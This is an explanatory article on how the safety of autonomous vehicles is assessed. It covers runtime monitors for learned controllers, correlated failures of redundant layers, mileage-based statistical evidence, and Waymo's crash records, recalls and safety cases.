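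A shield can also fail when the vehicle changes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tested a shield that calculated braking distance from outdated values. Collisions occurred mainly when the real braking force was low or the mass was high. For example, a 1,500 kg car with 9,000 N of braking force needs 33 m to stop from 20 m/s. If passengers and luggage bring it to 2,000 kg, it needs 44 m, and a shield that still uses the old mass lets it get 11 m too close. Correcting the shield's values eliminated the collisions and made the shield intervene more often at low braking force.

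### Why two imperfect layers fail together

Suppose a controller and a monitor each fail in one dangerous situation out of 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail in one out of a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why this is usually too optimistic. Some situations are harder than others, so a failure of one layer is a sign that the situation is hard, and this makes a failure of the other more likely. They give the probability that both fail as:

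P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure probabilities of the two layers. θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities in a particular situation, and the covariance measures how much θ_A and θ_B rise and fall together.

Suppose 1% of dangerous situations involve dense fog, and each layer fails in 10% of these and never in clear weather. Each layer then fails in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations. If only the fog connects their failures, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates, but still a tenth of the failure rate of a single layer.

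The covariance is hard to measure because developers would need to know how both layers perform across every kind of situation. Having separate teams write the two programs does not remove the covariance. Littlewood and Rushby cite careful experiments in which independently developed programs did not fail independently.

### A layer that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's main result avoids the covariance by using the probability that the simpler layer is "perfect", meaning that it contains no fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. Simplex designs assume a safety layer without faults, and this result replaces that assumption with a probability.

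The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that engineers could hope it had no design faults. Either system can shut down the reactor.

The proof takes three steps.

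1. The whole system can fail only if the complex layer fails on this demand and the simple layer is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple layer fails every time the complex one does.
3. Perfection is a fixed property of the design and does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing that the simple layer is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether the complex layer will fail this time, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

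If the complex layer fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple layer has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the result is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per demand

This would also solve the problem in the CARLA experiment. A perfect monitor has full coverage with every controller, and the calculation assumes no benefit from an imperfect one, so developers could update the controller and keep using the same figure for the monitor.

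The 1% is a measure of doubt about the monitor's design, which every car in the fleet shares, not a failure rate of one demand in a hundred. Over a million demands, the bound corresponds to an average of ten failures. That average combines a 99% chance of none with a 1% chance of up to 1,000, because an undiscovered flaw would affect every car.

Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for causes that could defeat both layers, such as a misunderstood requirement. They suggest 10⁻⁵, following the British nuclear practice of never assuming that a system's risk is below a set limit. This brings the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If developers reduced the other two probabilities to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would only fall to about 10⁻⁵.

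Assessors also have to estimate these probabilities, and their doubts about the two layers may be linked. For example, a failure in the complex layer may lead them to suspect that the engineers misunderstood the task, which would affect the simple layer too. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) presents a method that allows for such links. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that one probability is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that the other is, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on less than one demand in 100 million.

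### Can a monitor that relies on perception qualify?

Only part of the monitor can be proved correct. The code that calculates a stopping distance may be simple enough for a proof, but the monitor also has to infer from sensor data that there is a pedestrian in the road. Littlewood and Rushby say that the match between what a monitor checks and the real event varies from one demand to another, so it is a matter of "reliability, not perfection".

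American Airlines Flight 903 illustrates the difference. In 1997, a monitor on the Airbus A300 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. But the plane had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, as its designers had specified, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to regain control.

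A road vehicle could have the same problem. Buerkle and colleagues propose a monitor that flags objects whose measured acceleration is physically unrealistic, so it might flag a real car that a truck has just rammed. They also acknowledge that any monitor simpler than the main perception system can detect only some of that system's errors.

Driving also differs from a nuclear shutdown because either layer can put a reactor into a safe state, while a car travelling at 25 m/s can't stop at once. Even flawless software may therefore detect a hazard too late to prevent a crash.

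Littlewood and Rushby have a second formula for systems that operate continuously under the watch of a monitor:

rate of dangerous failures ≤ M + F · P

F is the failure rate of the main controller, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the controller and monitor share. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours, the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and a shared sensor fails dangerously once every 10,000 hours. The limit, M + F × P, is then 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the shared sensor accounts for 91% of it. Cutting the monitor's chance of being imperfect from 1% to 0.1% would lower the limit by only 8%.

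A monitor with its own lidar would remove the shared sensor from M. But if its lidar misses pedestrians in fog, and the controller's cameras do too, neither layer can be perfect at detecting them. The calculation then again involves two imperfect layers and an unknown covariance between their failures.

### What the layers may share

Separate software on separate computers can still fail for one reason.

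| Shared cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Dirt covers a lidar that both layers use | Give the monitor its own sensor of a different type |
| Map | A new stop sign is missing, so the policy drives on and the rule check approves | Compare the map with what the sensors detect |
| Training data | Few wheelchair users appear in the data, so two learned detectors both miss one | Make one detector work without learning |
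| Assumptions about other drivers | Both layers expect an oncoming car to keep to the speed limit | Let the safety layer allow for speeding |

Remedies can have costs of their own. If the safety layer allows for more speeding, for example, it will also reject more safe gaps.

The two layers' assumptions are probably the hardest to separate because they come from people. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. If another team had written a monitor from the same requirements, it might have ignored the pedestrian in Tempe too.

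Two layers can also fail because of how they are connected. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one with the better self-assessed health was in charge, but it couldn't send commands. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. They suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Uber suppressed emergency braking for a similar reason.

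*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends both diversity and safety monitors for autonomous vehicles. It advises developers not to assume that failures are independent, and to estimate their correlation from experiments where possible. It also notes that the extra components needed for diversity make a system more complex and give attackers more ways in.

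### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Engineers may split a requirement between two components, such as two safety layers, which can lower the grade required of each. A D requirement can become two B requirements, a C and an A, or a D and one that needs only ordinary quality management.

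The last option suits a learned policy because the monitor carries the whole D requirement, and nobody has to show that the neural network meets any safety grade. Every split, however, requires the components to be sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for single causes that could disable both components, and for faults that could spread from one to the other. A policy and a monitor that read the same object list would not be independent enough, because an object missing from the list is missing for both.

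Hardware is another obstacle. Buerkle and colleagues note that redundant learned perception needs accelerators and high-performance processors, on which it is hard to ensure the integrity required by ISO 26262. This is one reason they prefer a simple monitor that can run on certified hardware.

Validly splitting a safety requirement between two systems under ISO 26262 doesn't establish a crash rate. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, such as a failing chip, but not for design errors in software. A detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in dark clothing has no fault as ISO 26262 defines it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such limitations. So even engineers who have met the independence requirement can't multiply the failure rates of two perception systems to estimate how often both will fail together.

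### When the monitor acts without need

The crash-rate formula leaves out crashes that the monitor causes. A fuller version adds them:

crash rate = controller crashes × (1 − coverage) + false activations × chance that each causes a crash

A monitor that checks for danger ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in a million is a false alarm, it brakes needlessly about every 28 hours. Suppose the controller would crash once in 10,000 hours and the monitor's coverage is 80%. In that time the monitor prevents 0.8 crashes on average and brakes needlessly 360 times. If more than one in 450 of these stops led to a crash, for example because the driver behind could not react in time, the monitor would cause more crashes than it prevented. It could still be worthwhile if the crashes it caused were much less severe than the ones it prevented.

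The monitor in the CARLA experiment raised false alarms far more often, in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps per second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. Some were probably early warnings of a real crash, since the researchers counted any alert more than two seconds before a crash as false. Even so, a car that braked this often would be unusable. The monitor would need retuning to raise fewer alarms, which would probably reduce its coverage below the published figure.

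Buerkle and colleagues classify ghost objects as a comfort problem, not a safety-critical one. This is hard to accept for a car in fast traffic, and sudden braking has already injured test drivers. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a controller may learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that could trigger risky emergency braking by the monitor. False activations alone could then make a better controller less safe with the monitor.

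Tuning a monitor trades false alarms against missed errors. The monitor by Buerkle and colleagues is guaranteed to detect a position error only if the error is at least √2 times the sum of the grid cell size and a safety margin, plus an allowance for measurement uncertainty. With 20 cm cells and a 30 cm margin, this minimum is 71 cm before the allowance. Raising the margin to 50 cm would prevent some false alarms but increase the minimum to 99 cm, about the size of error that can put a vehicle in the wrong lane.

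A high detection rate doesn't show that a monitor is useful unless the false alarm rate is also known. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a monitor that warns about every input makes the system safe but useless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) runs the same scenarios in the CARLA simulator with and without a monitor, then compares the gain in safety with the driving time lost to stops.

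Another way to limit the harm is to respond more gently when the monitor's result is uncertain. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a monitor that can label a planned trajectory safe, unsafe or ambiguous, and suggests that ambiguous cases could trigger a response other than an alarm. For example, a car might ease off the accelerator instead of braking hard, which would do little harm if there were no danger.

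### Why add a monitor anyway?

In the CARLA experiment, the monitor made all five controllers safer at every traffic level, preventing at least 54% of the crashes each time. A developer who has C5 should therefore still fit the monitor, provided that false activations do little harm, which the experiment could not test. The results are mainly a reason for caution in predicting how safe a controller will be with a monitor. It would be a mistake to replace C2 with C5 because of tests without the monitor, or to promise a crash rate based on C2's coverage.

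Diverse sensing can also lower the covariance. In the fog example, both layers had trouble in the same 1% of situations. Suppose instead that a camera-based controller fails only in darkness and a lidar monitor only in heavy spray, with the same failure rates as before. The two could then fail together only in heavy spray at night, so joint failures would be much rarer than in the fog example. If heavy spray at night were rare enough, the joint failure rate could even be lower than the product of their individual failure rates.

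Evidence from aviation offers some support for this. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight control systems with diverse software have flown for a very long time, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that use diversity. They also cite experiments in which diverse programs were considerably more reliable on average. But an average doesn't show how much diversity helps a particular car, and aircraft software changes far less often than a driving model that developers retrain on new takeovers.

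Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part, which they admit is much more work. These tests need new scenarios, because a monitor tested only on recorded crashes of the old controller will show the same coverage after every update, however much the new controller's mistakes have changed.

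## What testing and road records can show

Testing the controller and monitor together, as Terrosi and colleagues recommend, measures their joint failures directly. But deaths are so rare that a vehicle must drive hundreds of millions of miles without one before the record is good evidence of safety, and developers usually change the software long before that.

### Zero deaths in n miles

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability p of a fatal event on every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without one is:

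(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Setting this to 5% gives pn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. So after n miles with no events:

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

If the true death rate were higher than 3/n per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be less than one in 20. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study, used that rate to calculate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

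Even then, the result would only show that the vehicle is probably no worse than human drivers. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance to 435 million miles. Proving that a vehicle is safer than human drivers takes many more miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite RAND's figure of about 5 billion miles for a vehicle that is 20% safer. About 43 people would die over that distance.

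Measuring the rate of more frequent events takes far less driving. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that human drivers in Waymo's comparison have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show a lower rate. This is why road studies mostly count injuries or police-reported crashes, but the rare errors that kill people may have different causes.

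The rule also fails if crashes come in clusters. Salako and Zhao point out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. If every cause produced three crashes, the upper limit on the crash rate after n miles without a crash would be 9/n per mile.

### What an update does to the evidence

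The 3/n rule assumes that the vehicle stays the same. Suppose a developer completes 275 million miles without a death and then retrains the policy. If the new version drives 10 million miles without a death, the rule applied to those miles alone gives an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate.

Miles driven before a software update still provide some evidence of the vehicle's safety, because much of the vehicle is unchanged. How much evidence they provide depends on what the update changed, including whether the monitor still detects the new controller's mistakes. The same uncertainty arises when the same software is used on new roads.

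### Adding evidence from before the road test

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown rate, and updates it with the test results. A complete prior is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues developed a conservative version in which assessors only have to state part of the prior, such as 90% confidence that the vehicle meets a design goal. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

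In the main example, the goal ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, 100 times better than human drivers. The claim to be tested is only that the rate is below the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. With no deaths, the least favourable prior allows two possibilities: the vehicle just meets the goal, or it is about as dangerous as a human driver. If θ is the initial confidence in the goal, the confidence after n miles is:

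θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply the odds by 2.1. Driving 69 million miles without a death is enough, because a vehicle that meets the goal has a 99% chance of doing so, and one at the human rate has a 47% chance.

That is a quarter of RAND's distance, but the test only raised confidence from 90% to 95%. With θ = 0.1, the method requires 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, verified safety subsystem could justify a strong prior. But such a subsystem still relies on perception, so 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers seems very hard to justify before the car has driven on public roads.

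If one death occurs, the same method requires far more miles, about 1.6 billion with θ = 0.9. The researchers assume that no vehicle can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the safe vehicle at that limit, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death looks like strong evidence that the vehicle is not the safe one.

Assessors can also use the method to apply evidence from an old version to a new one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs about 19 million more miles if assessors are 99% confident that it is no worse, and about 170 million if they are 80% confident. (The paper describes this second claim as "100 times safer than humans", but it uses the human rate.) Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so the first test would take it about five weeks and the second about ten months.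 A developer that updated its software more often than that would replace each version before finishing its test.

### Why disengagement counts are a poor measure

A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle's automated system hands over control or the safety driver takes it. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, but they are an imperfect substitute for crash counts because their number depends on the driver as well as the car. Like the takeovers described earlier, some disengagements don't correct a mistake. Zhao and colleagues add that drivers miss dangerous situations that end well by luck.

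How often drivers take over from the car depends partly on what their company tells them to do. If one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, they might do so 100 times in 100,000 miles. If another tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, they might do so only five times over the same distance, even if its car is more dangerous. A company can also lower its rate by testing on easier roads.

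A falling count may also reflect automation complacency instead of a better car. Even a real improvement over several years doesn't show that the latest update was safe. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough.

### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Driverless cars have no safety driver to disengage them, so researchers compare crash rates instead. The most detailed independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It examines crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024.

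Autonomous vehicle companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read 736 crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They kept 159, including doubtful cases, and 64 of the 159 involved Waymo cars with no driver. The comparison group was human drivers, who drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years. The data for both groups exclude freeways.

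| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| Total | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than human drivers', with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The mix of cities hardly affects this result, since if human drivers had spread their miles across the four cities as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.8 and the reduction 67%. The Austin result is weak evidence because it is based on two crashes.

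Differences in roads and reporting could matter more. Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco, while the human figures include Oakland and surrounding areas. Arizona requires drivers to report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which may raise the human crash rate in Phoenix. The researchers also acknowledge that deciding which Waymo crashes to count was subjective.

Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

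None of the Waymo crashes was fatal. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's comparison covers more recent driving, with 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.67 per million miles, 82% below its human benchmark of 3.77. The company also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

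A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be between 85% and 99%. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

Clubic also describes a 32% correction to the human injury rate for unreported crashes. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75%. In the IIHS study, the human injury rate was 1.49 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's rate was also lower, at 0.28, because the researchers had removed minor crashes. The two comparisons therefore give similar relative reductions but different crash rates for both people and robotaxis.

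Both also rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Critics also object to comparing robotaxis with the average human-driven fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that this comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The objection is fair when the claim is about the driving software, but weaker when it is about public safety, because robotaxis share the road with that average fleet. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University objects that safety dashboards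 can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams.

Crash counts are a poor measure of safety without mileage. Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), but that count doesn't show whether Waymo is more dangerous than its competitors or drives more. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

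### Closed lanes, police officers and school buses

Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, so it excludes freeways, where the company's cars entered construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco area in April and May 2026. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which meant that one safety goal overrode another.

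Waymo paused freeway trips in May, recalled its cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco the next day.

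On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order remains in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and fixes. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too.

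Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The first concerns 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy the day after it filed the recalls.

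The second recall follows a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. If AutoSpies' account of the filing is accurate, the software recognised the signal but no longer obeyed it once the officer was out of view. The Uber car in Tempe also lost important information when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

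Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's update to fix the problem had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### How both records can be true

A crash rate is an average over all driving, so rare situations barely affect it, and a low rate can hide poor handling of them. Suppose a robotaxi meets a closed lane once every 100,000 miles and enters one in ten of them, and one entry in 50 leads to a crash. This adds one crash per 50 million miles, or 0.02 per million, to a rate such as 1.28 crashes per million miles. If human drivers enter one closed lane in 1,000, the robotaxi makes this mistake 100 times as often, but the resulting crashes raise its overall rate by only 1.6%.

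The construction workers behind the cones face all of that extra risk. The crash rate also doesn't count entries into a closure that end without contact, although each one shows the same fault. Because all the cars run similar software, the fault can recur wherever the same situation arises, as it did when three cars entered the same closure.

The 3/n rule is more practical for testing how a car handles a single situation than for estimating its rate of deaths. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in 100, a developer needs about 300 closures without an entry. To show fewer than one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. The closures must also vary, since 300 passes through the same set of cones are not 300 independent tests.

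### What each layer contributed

Fleet totals measure the combined effect of the policy, the checker, the fallback controller, remote assistance and the choice of roads. A rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles could come from a policy that would cause 2.56 on its own, with the other layers preventing half, or from one that would cause 128, with the other layers preventing 99%. If the share prevented then fell by one percentage point, the rate would rise to 1.31 in the first case and double to 2.56 in the second.

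To tell these vehicles apart, assessors would need records of every rejected trajectory, emergency stop and remote intervention, and simulations of what would have happened without each one. The NHTSA data are far less complete. Teoh and colleagues ask the agency to record whether software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact, and to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance.

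### What a safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires one for autonomous vehicles. Developers must state their claims, support each with evidence, address a long list of possible hazards and have the case independently assessed. They must also choose measurements that would show if a claim stopped being true, and keep tracking them after release. The standard does not set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

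ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example because a sensor has limited range or the designers overlooked a situation. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous situations to an acceptable level, search for unknown ones and keep monitoring vehicles on the road.

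Freeway closures were a known hazardous situation for Waymo by May 2026 at the latest. A safety case for returning to freeways would need a claim such as "the car does not enter closed lanes", evidence from many different closures, and a count of how often cars entered closed lanes per closure encountered. The 11 incidents in October and November would have been evidence against that claim even though nobody was hurt, and a low crash rate on city streets could not have offset them.
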